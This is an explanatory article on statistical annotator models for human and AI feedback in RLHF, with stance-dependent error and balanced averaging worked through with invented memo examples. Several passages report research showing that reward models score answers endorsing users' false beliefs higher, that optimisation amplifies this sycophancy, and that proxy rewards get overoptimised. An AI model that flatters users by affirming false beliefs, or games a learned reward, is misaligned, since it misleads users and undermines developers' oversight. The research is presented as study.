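# Annotator models with stance-dependent error for human and AI feedback data

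## Preference labels, annotators and prior stance

An annotator model is a statistical model that infers the quality of items from the judgements of many fallible annotators. An annotator is a person or AI system that labels, rates or compares items, which can be statements, answers, memos or pairs of answers. The simplest annotator models give each annotator a fixed error rate. Models with stance-dependent error let the chance of a mistake vary with what the annotator believed beforehand, so that a supporter and an opponent of a policy can err in opposite directions on the same memo about it.

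Developers need models of annotator error most where they have nothing to check the annotators against. Suppose a city council asks an AI system whether to introduce a congestion charge, and the system writes a memo in favour. Whatever the council decides, nobody will see how the same city would have fared in the same years under the other choice. Outcomes therefore give only weak evidence of whether the advice was good, and they arrive long after the developer has to decide whether the system should write more memos like this one. The developer has to rely instead on people who read the memo and judge it.

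Annotators are easier to check on many other tasks. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked for the name of the South African president. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the user preferred the second answer. This question has a gold label, an independently established correct answer, so anyone can look it up and check the annotator. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can often supply gold labels automatically. The congestion memo has no gold label, and although a panel of transport economists could review it, they would be annotators too, and some of them will have had views on congestion charges for years.

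### Forms of feedback and reward models

Annotators usually give their judgement in one of three forms. A binary label puts a memo in one of two classes, such as sound or unsound. A rating places it on a scale, for instance from 1 to 7, though one person's 5 may be another's 6. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Comparisons do not require annotators to share a scale, but they do not show how good either answer is, so the preferred one may still be bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists rankings of several answers, annotations against explicit rules and written critiques. It warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that the labels of a mathematical dataset are, because annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, reasonable annotators disagree, and some reward a confident tone even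 when the answer is wrong.

The usual statistical model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a quality score q and sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(q(A)) / [exp(q(A)) + exp(q(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B)))].

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference q(A) − q(B). Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other is preferred with probability 0.73, and one that scores 2 higher with probability 0.88. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can show how far apart two answers are but not how good either one is.

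A reward model is a program, usually an adapted language model, that assigns a score of this kind to any request and answer. Developers collect many comparisons and adjust the reward model until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its scores, makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

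The learned score is a proxy for quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model the true reward as unobserved, so in their experiments they replaced the annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established that in such set-ups, true reward first rises as the system optimises against the learned score, then levels off or falls.

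Errors that are all in the same direction are a particular problem because optimisation strengthens whatever the score favours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a simple version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Under weak optimisation, a trait such as agreeing with the user becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with the reward among the answers the system would have given before optimisation, and the increase is roughly proportional to that covariance. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user hinted at a false belief. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of these questions, answers that endorsed the belief had a higher average score than answers that corrected it. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of many generated answers, agreement with the false belief became more frequent on those questions and less frequent on the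 rest.

The standard model also assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, as Liu and colleagues point out. When annotators differ, developers who pool their comparisons still get a single score. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that score depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons, the label model and the loss function, so it is not a neutral measure of "human preference". Together, these choices act as a rule for combining conflicting opinions. Choosing an annotator model therefore means choosing such a rule.

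### Stance, item direction and the prior-agreement effect

Stance is the position an annotator held on the question before seeing the item. Researchers have to record it in advance, since reading the item may change it. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, a study of how people read about genetically modified food, shows a common method. Before reading, participants rated their agreement that such foods are safe on a six-point scale. The researchers counted 1 to 3 as disagreement and 4 to 6 as agreement. This groups people who lean slightly towards safety with those who are certain of it, but the researchers kept the original answers for a separate analysis of how extreme each stance was.

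Item direction is the side of the question that an item's content supports. It is the same for every reader, whereas whether an item agrees with an annotator also depends on the annotator. In the study of genetically modified food, a passage supporting the food's safety counted as "myside" for participants who had agreed with the statement and as "otherside" for those who had not.

The side a claim supports is also separate from whether it is true. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) used 56 claims on 14 disputed issues, with true and false claims on both sides. On biofuels, a true claim on one side was that replacing fossil fuels with biomass can reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A false claim on the same side was that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. Without this mix, a researcher could not tell whether biofuel supporters reject opposing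 claims for opposing biofuel or for being false.

The prior-agreement effect is the change in an annotator's rating caused by the item agreeing with the annotator's stance, with the item's quality held fixed. Measuring it directly would mean comparing the rating an annotator gave with the rating the same annotator would have given to an equally good item on the opposite side, and nobody observes both. Researchers can compare one annotator's ratings of different items on the two sides, but then they must know that the items are equally good. They can also compare supporters' and opponents' ratings of the same item, but then the two groups must not differ in anything else that affects ratings, such as expertise. Researchers found long ago that some such effect exists. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* lists many experiments in which people judged an argument better when its conclusion suited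 them, and *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* extends the question to AI systems, which now do much of the annotating.

The effect overlaps with sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to affirm what its user believes, but the two are distinct. Shapira and colleagues use "stance" to mean the user's stance, as revealed in the user's message. An annotator may favour an answer that pleases the user without sharing the user's belief. An annotator may also favour the answer that matches their own belief, which Shapira and colleagues call "self-agreement". This looks like sycophancy whenever the annotator and user believe the same thing.

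The two stances coincide when the same person writes the request and judges the answers. Datasets differ in this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena, where real users of an open platform vote between two answers, and HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, for which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when the people who wrote the requests label the answers than when independent annotators do, but they do not test this.

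### Three kinds of error

Annotators can make random errors. A tired reader, for example, might miss a flaw in one memo and imagine one in another. These errors matter less as more annotators read each memo, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

General leniency is the habit of accepting items or rating them highly regardless of quality. It does not cancel out if most annotators share it, but it distorts the ranking of memos less because it raises the scores of good and bad ones alike. In a pairwise comparison, it has no effect if it adds the same amount to both scores, since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only their difference.

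Error that depends on whether an annotator's stance matches a memo's direction differs from both random error and leniency. It raises the ratings of some memos and lowers those of others, so it can reverse their order, and it does not cancel when a supporting memo is compared with an opposing one. Adding more annotators with the same stance does not average it out. Psychologists who study misinformation separate similar components. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports separate measures of a reader's truth sensitivity, acceptance threshold and myside bias, which correspond roughly to low random error, leniency and stance-dependent error.

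### The memo example

An invented example illustrates the differences. Annotators read memos on a policy that some of them support and others oppose. Each memo either supports or opposes the policy, and is either sound, meaning that its evidence and reasoning justify its conclusion, or unsound. All four combinations occur, because a careful writer can make a sound case for either side of a difficult question. The annotators label each memo "sound" or "unsound", and the probability that an annotator answers "sound" is as follows.

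| | Memo agrees with the annotator's stance | Memo disagrees with the annotator's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Sound memo | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Unsound memo | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The annotator accepts 60 per cent of unsound memos on their own side but only 40 per cent of sound memos on the other side. Soundness raises the probability of acceptance by 35 percentage points on either side. Agreement raises it by 55 points, for sound and unsound memos alike, and this is the prior-agreement effect. If every annotator supports the policy, unsound memos in favour of it will get more approval than sound memos against it, however many annotators the developer hires.

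The layout follows a classic 1983 experiment on logical reasoning, whose results were in one respect worse. Participants accepted 92 per cent of invalid arguments with a believable conclusion and 46 per cent of valid arguments with an unbelievable one, as recounted in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018). From 22 later studies with 993 participants, Trippas and colleagues concluded that believability generally changes how readily people accept an argument but has little effect on how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Similarly, in the memo example, the gap between sound and unsound memos is the same in both columns, whether measured in probability or in log-odds, where it is about 2.5.

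If the four kinds of memo are equally common, an analyst who has the labels but knows neither the stances nor the directions sees an annotator who accepts 67.5 per cent of sound memos and 32.5 per cent of unsound ones. An annotator who makes only random errors, and is right 67.5 per cent of the time whatever the memo's direction, would produce the same rates. A lenient annotator who accepts 85 per cent of sound memos and 50 per cent of unsound ones would have the same overall accuracy. Of these three, only the annotator in the table is more likely to accept certain unsound memos than certain sound ones, and overall accuracy does not show this.

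There are three competing approaches to such labels. The first is to average them, in the hope that most of the errors will cancel across a large and mixed group of annotators. The second is to estimate each annotator's reliability from the labels and weight their labels accordingly, as the 1979 Dawid–Skene model does using agreement between annotators. The third is to include stance in the model, so that a verdict of "sound" counts for more when the memo opposes the annotator's side.

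## Whether stance changes ratings, and whether that is an error

A model that includes stance is worth building only if stance noticeably changes the labels people give. Using the model to correct labels also assumes that the change is an error, and there are good arguments that it sometimes isn't.

### Stance in crowd labels

The most direct way to look for the effect is to ask annotators for their opinions and compare these with their labels. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju did this in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, where annotators judged whether statements on disputed topics were neutral or biased. The task is about wording, so annotators can do it correctly without knowing which side is right. For example, "The charge is a tax on the poor" is an opinionated sentence whatever one thinks of congestion charges, but an opponent of the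 charge may not notice. In a follow-up experiment in 2019, the same researchers reported that annotators with strong opinions tended to produce biased labels. Gemalmaz and Yin later used a similar task, in which annotators sorted statements into fact and opinion.

In fact-checking, researchers can use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers as an outside standard for judging labels. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, collected thousands of crowd judgments on statements that experts had already assessed, and recorded the annotators' political background to see how it affected their reliability. In a similar study, *Crowdsourcing truthfulness*, La Barbera, Roitero and Mizzaro (2020) reported a clear tendency among annotators to trust content that matched their own beliefs, even when experts had marked it as false.

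A later and larger test from the same research group did not find this. In Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), 302 annotators in the United States made 2,200 judgments of the truthfulness of 180 political statements. For each judgment, Soprano calculated how far the annotator had overrated or underrated the statement compared with the experts. If party loyalty mattered, annotators would overrate their own party's statements more than annotators from the other party did. The test for this interaction between the annotator's party and the statement's party gave F = 1.59 and p = 0.112, meaning that differences at least this large would occur about 11 per cent of the time if no interaction existed.

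This null result is weaker than it looks. Two of the four parties that the statements came from were Australian. Few American annotators have a stance on the Australian Labor Party, so about half of the comparison could not have shown a loyalty effect. Only 27 per cent of the annotators, about 80 people, were Republicans. Party is also a rough proxy for stance, since a Democrat can agree with a Republican senator about a particular bill. Only 11 per cent of the 2,742 people who started the task completed it, and those who did may have been unusually careful.

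Soprano also asked annotators how much they liked the speaker of each statement, and did find that the more they liked the speaker, the more they overrated the statement, with a rank correlation of 0.25. The relationship is modest, with liking accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in ranks. It may also run partly in the other direction, because annotators rated the speaker during the same task, and a statement that seemed true could have made them like its speaker more. But it suggests that an annotator's attitude to the particular speaker matters more than a shared party label.

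*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary evidence that combining the judgments of dissimilar annotators may reduce political bias, which would be impossible if annotators' politics didn't affect their labels. Together, these experiments make it likely that stance affects crowd labels on political material, but they don't establish how much. The researchers used different tasks, scales and measures of stance, and the results range from a clear effect to no detectable effect. The 55-point gap in the memo example is therefore an illustration and not a typical value.

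### Attitudes towards AI

When annotators check the output of an AI system, their attitude to AI can affect their labels even if they have no stake in the content. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, using a task with gold labels. Annotators saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled which were wrong. Of the 2,784 annotators, 1,230 had answered six questions about AI and automation roughly a week earlier.

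Annotators with a favourable attitude to AI accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. The link between a favourable attitude and lower accuracy remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Whether the system's first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no clear difference to annotators' later labels.

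This result does not show that sceptics are generally better annotators, because four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored per person had a wrong figure. Someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent of the time if one figure in twenty had been wrong. Sceptics made fewer wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections, as one would expect if they simply demanded more before accepting a figure. This resembles the general leniency described earlier, except that it applies to a particular source. It would distort a comparison between an AI system's memo and a human economist's memo, but not a comparison between two memos from the same system. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, so people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways that affect accuracy.

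### The user's view and the annotator's own stance

The best-known evidence from preference data is a 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing comparisons between AI answers. According to Shapira and colleagues, it found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

This result concerns the user's beliefs, so it does not show that annotators favour what they themselves believe. To separate that bias from one toward the user's beliefs, a researcher would need cases where the annotator and the user disagree. A dataset that records only the user's message and the winning answer doesn't identify those cases.

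The two biases have different effects when developers pool the labels. Shapira and colleagues point out that a bias towards the user's view can appear on requests from both supporters and opponents of the same policy, so the reward model learns to favour agreement rather than either side. A bias towards the annotator's own stance favours the side with more annotators, for every user.

Training can amplify both. Shapira and colleagues' analysis covers any trait of an answer, including the side it takes. In the idealised form of RLHF that they study, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

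(probability before training) × exp(β × reward),

where β measures the strength of optimisation. Suppose that a system writes supporting and opposing memos equally often, and that all of them are equally sound. Each annotator prefers the memo on their own side with probability 0.8, and 60 per cent of the annotators support the policy. A supporting memo then beats an opposing one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a difference in reward of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With β = 1, the system writes supporting memos 56 per cent of the time. With β = 5 the share is 77 per cent, and with β = 10 it is 92 per cent. A moderate majority among the annotators has become near-unanimity in the output, although neither kind of memo is better.

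The change is smaller when the system almost always gives the same kind of answer before training, because there are few answers of the other kind for training to promote. Shapira and colleagues also observed the effect of training directly, finding that a model agreed with users' false beliefs more often after RLHF than before.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such answers more common. The method requires someone to know that the belief is false. That is feasible for trivia questions, but for a contested policy it would require the gold label that the developer lacks.

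### A Bayesian defence of favouring agreeable advice

So far, "bias" has meant any effect of stance on a label, but such an effect can be reasonable. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you are right to think less of the stranger as a source of information. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built a theory of newspapers on this point in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers are unsure how good a newspaper is and reason by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They therefore think better of a newspaper whose reports match what they already had reason to expect.

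A small calculation shows how this works for the memo on the congestion charge. Suppose a competent adviser reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 50 per cent of the time. A reader thinks the adviser is equally likely to be either and, from earlier reading, that there is an 80 per cent chance the charge would benefit the city. A competent adviser would then support the charge with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

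| | Memo supports the charge | Memo opposes the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this conclusion from a competent adviser | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Probability of this conclusion from an incompetent adviser | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reader's updated probability that the adviser is competent | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The reader rates the agreeable adviser much higher. A second reader, who gives the charge only a 20 per cent chance, gets the same numbers with the columns swapped. The two would look like biased annotators, although both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

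Whether their ratings are also accurate depends on where their beliefs came from. If charges like this one benefit 80 per cent of the cities that introduce them, then 60 per cent of the advisers who support them are competent, against 34 per cent of those who oppose them. In that case, the supporting annotator's ratings are right on average and the opposing annotator's are wrong. If the true rate is 50 per cent, an adviser's conclusion is no evidence of competence, and both annotators are misled. The defence therefore applies only to well-founded beliefs, and two annotators' opposite beliefs about the same success rate cannot both be well founded.

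It is also weaker when annotators can judge the argument itself. Suppose a competent adviser is ten times as likely as an incompetent one to produce reasoning as good as the memo's, whichever side the memo takes. The reader's probability that the adviser is competent then rises to 0.94 for a supporting memo and 0.84 for an opposing one, and the gap shrinks from 26 percentage points to 10. Prior belief matters most when an annotator skims the memo or lacks the expertise to assess it.

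The defence also doesn't justify arbitrarily large effects. In the calculation, the reader's odds that the adviser is competent are about 2.8 times as high after an agreeable memo as after a disagreeable one. For a reader certain that the charge would work, the ratio would be at most 9, because even competent advisers are wrong a tenth of the time. In the memo example, the odds that the annotator answers "sound" are 28.5 times as high when the memo agrees with their stance. If an annotator's probability of answering "sound" is about the same as the probability they assign to the memo being competent, only part of that effect could be rational under these assumptions. But an annotator who answers "sound" only when the latter probability passes a strict cut-off could turn a small difference in belief into a large difference in labels, so a large effect doesn't prove irrationality.

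The developer wants to know what the memo adds to existing opinion, but even a fully rational annotator's rating combines the two. If 1,000 annotators formed their view of congestion charges from the same few newspaper articles, those articles influence all 1,000 ratings. The average then looks like overwhelming evidence about the memo when much of it is evidence about the articles. In the calculation above, a developer who knew the reader's prior belief could remove its influence and recover a probability of 0.5 for both memos, which is the right answer for someone with no view on the charge and no other information about the adviser. Bayesian reasoning can therefore justify an annotator's stance-dependent rating without giving the developer a reason to leave stance out of the model.

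Gentzkow and Shapiro drew a similar conclusion about newspapers. Because readers reward reports that match their expectations, a newspaper can gain a reputation for quality by slanting its reports, which can leave everyone worse off. They predicted less slant where readers later receive independent evidence of the truth. Training an AI system on such ratings creates the same incentive, and raters of the congestion memo never receive clear independent evidence.

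### Disagreement as information

The Bayesian argument assumes that there is a right answer. Part of the dispute over a congestion charge is about values, such as how to weigh cleaner air for residents against the cost to people who have to drive. Supporters and opponents who agree on every forecast may still disagree about this, and their labels will then differ without either group being mistaken.

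Several annotation researchers have argued that developers should preserve such differences, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews their work. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that developers should often treat variation in human labels as signal instead of noise. Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning, which retains dissenting perspectives that a majority vote would discard. The developer decides which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions, and the model predicts how such jurors would label an item. Davani and colleagues showed that on subjective tasks, models that preserve individual annotators' perspectives can outperform models trained on the majority label. If these researchers are right, a model that treats every effect of stance as error will remove some of the information the developer set out to collect.

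But disagreement carries information about values only if the labels express views that annotators actually hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change almost at random when they are asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100.

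One PRISM annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a rating of zero to a reworded version. Across all pairs of PluriHarms requests that differed only in wording, 16.7 per cent of annotators' paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator had rated identical content at least 15 points differently. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 of these cases, and in another 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important.

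These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. Since these verdicts depend on annotators who contradict themselves, it is hard to interpret every disagreement as a difference in values.

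Removing the inconsistent annotators did not necessarily make the verdicts better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their comparison of differently worded requests also used only seven pairs of requests and 100 annotators. The rating scale could explain part of the 13-point gap, since someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

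Their most useful finding for stance models may be that annotators' ideology, demographics and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. This suggests that adding a stance term to a model would not capture the instability, and that removing unstable annotators would not remove the influence of stance. For example, a committed opponent of congestion charges will reject the same supporting memo every time, and so pass any test of consistency. Developers can repeat some items to check whether an annotator's answer is stable, but this does not show whether the answer reflects a value, a well-founded belief or a prejudice.

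### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a developer should correct for stance also depends on why the developer consulted the annotators. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Under extension, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. Under evidence, they help establish something independent of the developer, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. Under authority, they help decide how the system should behave, as a representative group of citizens might, and their decision counts because of who they are.

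| Role of the annotators | What the effect of stance is | How to choose annotators and combine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | An error whenever it departs from what the developer would have said | Choose people who can predict the developer's view; check them against the developer's labels |
| Evidence about a fact | An error when it makes labels less accurate | Choose people with relevant knowledge; a majority verdict may be defensible |
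| Evidence about a community's opinion | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Choose a representative sample; report the share on each side |
| Authority | A legitimate influence on the decision | Choose a random or representative group; use a fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

Coyne notes that high agreement between annotators is a sensible check for extension and for evidence about facts, since everyone is aiming at the same target. It is a poor check for the other two roles, where a diverse group should be expected to disagree. This affects any method that estimates reliability from agreement, including the Dawid–Skene model. An annotator who often disagrees with the rest may be careless or may belong to a minority with few members in the sample, and only carelessness justifies a low weight.

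Coyne recommends that developers divide an annotation task into dimensions and choose a role for each. For the congestion memo, they could ask transport analysts whether its traffic forecasts follow from the data, and treat the labels as evidence about a fact. They could ask trained staff, in the role of extension, whether the memo follows the company's rules on political advice. They could ask a representative group of residents how much weight the memo should give to costs for drivers. Asking only "Which memo do you prefer?" combines all three judgments in one label, and no annotator model can then identify how much of the effect of stance was error.

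### Three meanings of quality

The "true quality" that annotator models are often said to recover can mean several things. It can mean correctness, which for a memo is soundness. It can mean approval across stances, which a developer can measure with the balanced average (the mean rating with each stance group weighted equally). Or it can mean what each group prefers, in which case a memo has one quality for supporters and another for opponents.

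These meanings can lead to different rankings. The table below uses the acceptance rates from the memo example and adds an evasive memo, which recommends a further study without giving a good reason. This memo offends nobody, and 70 per cent of each group accept it.

| Memo | Justifies its conclusion | Accepted by supporters | Accepted by opponents | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, supports the policy | Yes | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
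| Sound, opposes the policy | Yes | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| Unsound, supports the policy | No | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Evasive | No | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The two sound memos rank first on correctness. The evasive memo has the highest average approval across stances, so a system trained on that balanced average would learn to avoid taking a position. If only supporters' preferences count, the sound opposing memo ranks last, below even the unsound one.

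A developer needs a model of annotator error only to estimate correctness. The developer can calculate approval across stances or each group's preference directly from the labels, provided that the annotators' stances are recorded and each group is a fair sample. Correctness has to be inferred, and models for inferring it must assume that each memo has a true label, which annotators on both sides are trying to report with varying success.

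## The case for simple averaging

The simplest way to estimate whether a memo is sound is to count its labels. In a majority vote, the developer accepts the label that more than half of the annotators gave. The plain mean preserves the proportion by taking the share of annotators who answered "sound", or the average rating if they used a scale. Both methods count every annotator once, so the result depends on whom the developer recruited.

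The balanced average removes this dependence as far as stance is concerned. If m(S) and m(O) are the mean ratings given by supporters and opponents, the plain mean and the balanced average both have the form

t × m(S) + (1 − t) × m(O),

where t is the weight on supporters. In the plain mean, t equals the supporters' share of the annotators, and in the balanced average it is one half. A developer who wants to know what a whole city would think of the memo, and knows that 55 per cent of residents support the policy, can set t to 0.55. Statisticians call this reweighting to a target population.

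Reweighting is harder when the developer wants to match the population on several characteristics at once, because the sample may contain nobody with a particular combination of age, region and party. Model-based reweighting fills these gaps with predictions. In *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds*, t'Serstevens, Cerina and Piccillo (2024) fitted a model to predict how accurate each type of person would find each tweet, then weighted the predictions by the number of people of that type in the United States.

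Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, applied the method to AI preference data. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models, and fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. A language model's score for a given annotator is

baseline + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment)/√3.

Petrova and colleagues obtained a score for the population by replacing the annotator's own adjustments with averages weighted by population figures. A language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups. But annotators chose their own topics, so the smaller effect of politics is weak evidence about memos on a disputed policy.

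### Advantages of averaging

A plain mean has no parameters to estimate wrongly. A model that gives each annotator one rate of accepting sound memos and another of accepting unsound ones has two parameters per annotator, or four if the rates depend on stance. An annotator who labels twelve memos, three of each kind, provides only three labels per rate. The developer must estimate these rates without knowing which memos are sound, and any mistake affects the weight of every label that annotator gives. The model may assign high error rates to careful annotators who are in the minority, and so discount their labels. A mean gives their labels the same weight as everyone else's, although a majority can still outvote them. Model-based reweighting loses part of this advantage because its predictions can be wrong.

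Averaging is also transparent. Supporters and opponents of a congestion charge can agree on the rule before anyone reads a memo, and anyone with the labels can check the result. t'Serstevens and colleagues see a political benefit in this, because many Americans distrust professional fact-checkers and may accept a verdict more readily if people like them had a known share in it.

The main statistical argument is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a memo's position rate it, and their biases are equally large, the extra approval from supporters offsets the approval that opponents withhold, and the developer doesn't need to know how large the biases are.

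### Averaging in the memo example

Let p be the share of supporters in a large pool of annotators who behave as in the memo example. Sixty per cent of supporters and 5 per cent of opponents approve an unsound memo in favour of the policy, so the share of the pool that approves it is 0.60p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.55p. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Memo | Share of the pool that accepts it | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
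|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, supports the policy | 0.40 + 0.55p | 0.675 | 0.840 | 0.895 |
| Sound, opposes the policy | 0.95 − 0.55p | 0.675 | 0.510 | 0.455 |
| Unsound, supports the policy | 0.05 + 0.55p | 0.325 | 0.490 | 0.545 |
| Unsound, opposes the policy | 0.60 − 0.55p | 0.325 | 0.160 | 0.105 |

In an evenly divided pool, acceptance depends only on whether the memo is sound. The majority is right about all four kinds of memo when p is between about 0.18 and 0.82. At p = 0.9, it accepts the unsound supporting memo and rejects the sound opposing one.

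This is a wide margin of safety, given that stance affects each annotator more than soundness does. The margin is wide because the effects of the two groups' stances partly cancel, even when one group is much larger. Averaged across the pool, a supporting memo scores 0.55(2p − 1) higher than an equally sound opposing one. Soundness adds 0.35, so the order of the two memos reverses only when 0.55(2p − 1) exceeds 0.35, which again means when p is above about 0.82.

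However, the majority in a sample becomes unreliable before the majority of the pool becomes wrong. At p = 0.8, only 51 per cent of the pool accept a sound opposing memo, so a developer who drew annotators at random would need about 6,800 of them for a 95 per cent chance that the majority accepted it. In an evenly divided pool, about 20 would be enough.

The balanced average gives the figures in the p = 0.5 column whatever the real value of p, as long as the developer has recorded each annotator's stance and has annotators from both groups.

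### Random error and shared bias

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, describe what averaging does with a simple model:

judgment = truth + group offset + individual noise.

The group offset is the difference between the truth about an item and the average judgment that a whole group, such as all liberal annotators, would give. The noise is each person's deviation from that group average. If the noise is independent across annotators and has variance σ², the mean of k annotators from the group has noise variance σ²/k. With 100 annotators, the typical random error is a tenth of one person's. The offset doesn't shrink, because it is the same for every annotator in the group.

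Balancing two groups replaces their separate offsets with the average of the two, which is zero if the offsets are equal and opposite. Any bias the groups share remains in full. Suppose that polished writing makes everyone 25 percentage points more likely to accept an unsound memo. Supporters then accept 85 per cent of polished unsound memos on their own side, and opponents accept 30 per cent of the same memos. The balanced average is 57.5 per cent, which is more than half, so a balanced crowd of any size will approve these memos.

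Cancellation also fails when one side is more biased than the other. Suppose opponents behave as in the memo example, but supporters accept 67.5 per cent of sound memos regardless of direction. The balanced average is then 0.81 for a sound opposing memo but only 0.54 for a sound supporting one, because the supporters have no bias to offset the opponents' bias.

Errors can remain after averaging even when they are uncorrelated between annotators, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out in their discussion of annotators under stress. If tired annotators prefer shorter answers, and each gets tired independently of the others, the average still moves towards shorter answers. Correlation instead reduces the number of effectively independent judgments, so the average is less precise than the number of annotators suggests.

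### The cost of balancing

Balancing an uneven pool has a cost, because it puts half the weight on the smaller group. With n annotators, a share p of supporters and a noise variance of σ² in each group, the supporters' mean has variance σ²/(np) and the opponents' mean σ²/(n(1 − p)). The variance of the balanced average is therefore

¼ × [σ²/(np) + σ²/(n(1 − p))] = (σ²/n) × 1/(4p(1 − p)).

An evenly divided pool of the same size would have variance σ²/n, so the imbalance multiplies the variance by 1/(4p(1 − p)). This factor is 1.56 at p = 0.8 and 2.78 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, 100 annotators give the same variance as 36 from an evenly divided pool. Survey statisticians call this kind of ratio a design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê define it in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under a simple random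 sample of the same size.

The formula assumes that the two groups' labels are equally variable, which isn't true of individual memos in the example. Supporters nearly all accept a sound supporting memo, while opponents split 40 to 60. At p = 0.9, the group whose labels vary most, the opponents, is also the smaller one, and the variance is 4.3 times what it would be in an evenly divided pool. For a sound opposing memo, the ratio is only 1.3. The figure of 2.78 is the average of the two ratios. Spencer's *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* gives a more general formula for when the weights are related to the answers.

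In small panels, balancing can do more harm than good. Suppose nine supporters and one opponent of a policy read a sound memo in favour of it. If the opponent rejects the memo, which happens with probability 0.6, the balanced average cannot exceed one half even if all nine supporters accept it. One person's prejudice then blocks a memo that a simple majority would almost certainly accept. It is better to recruit equal numbers from each group at the start, as Resnick and colleagues did when they collected 18 judgments per article from each of three groups: liberals, moderates and conservatives.

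### Evidence from fact-checking crowds

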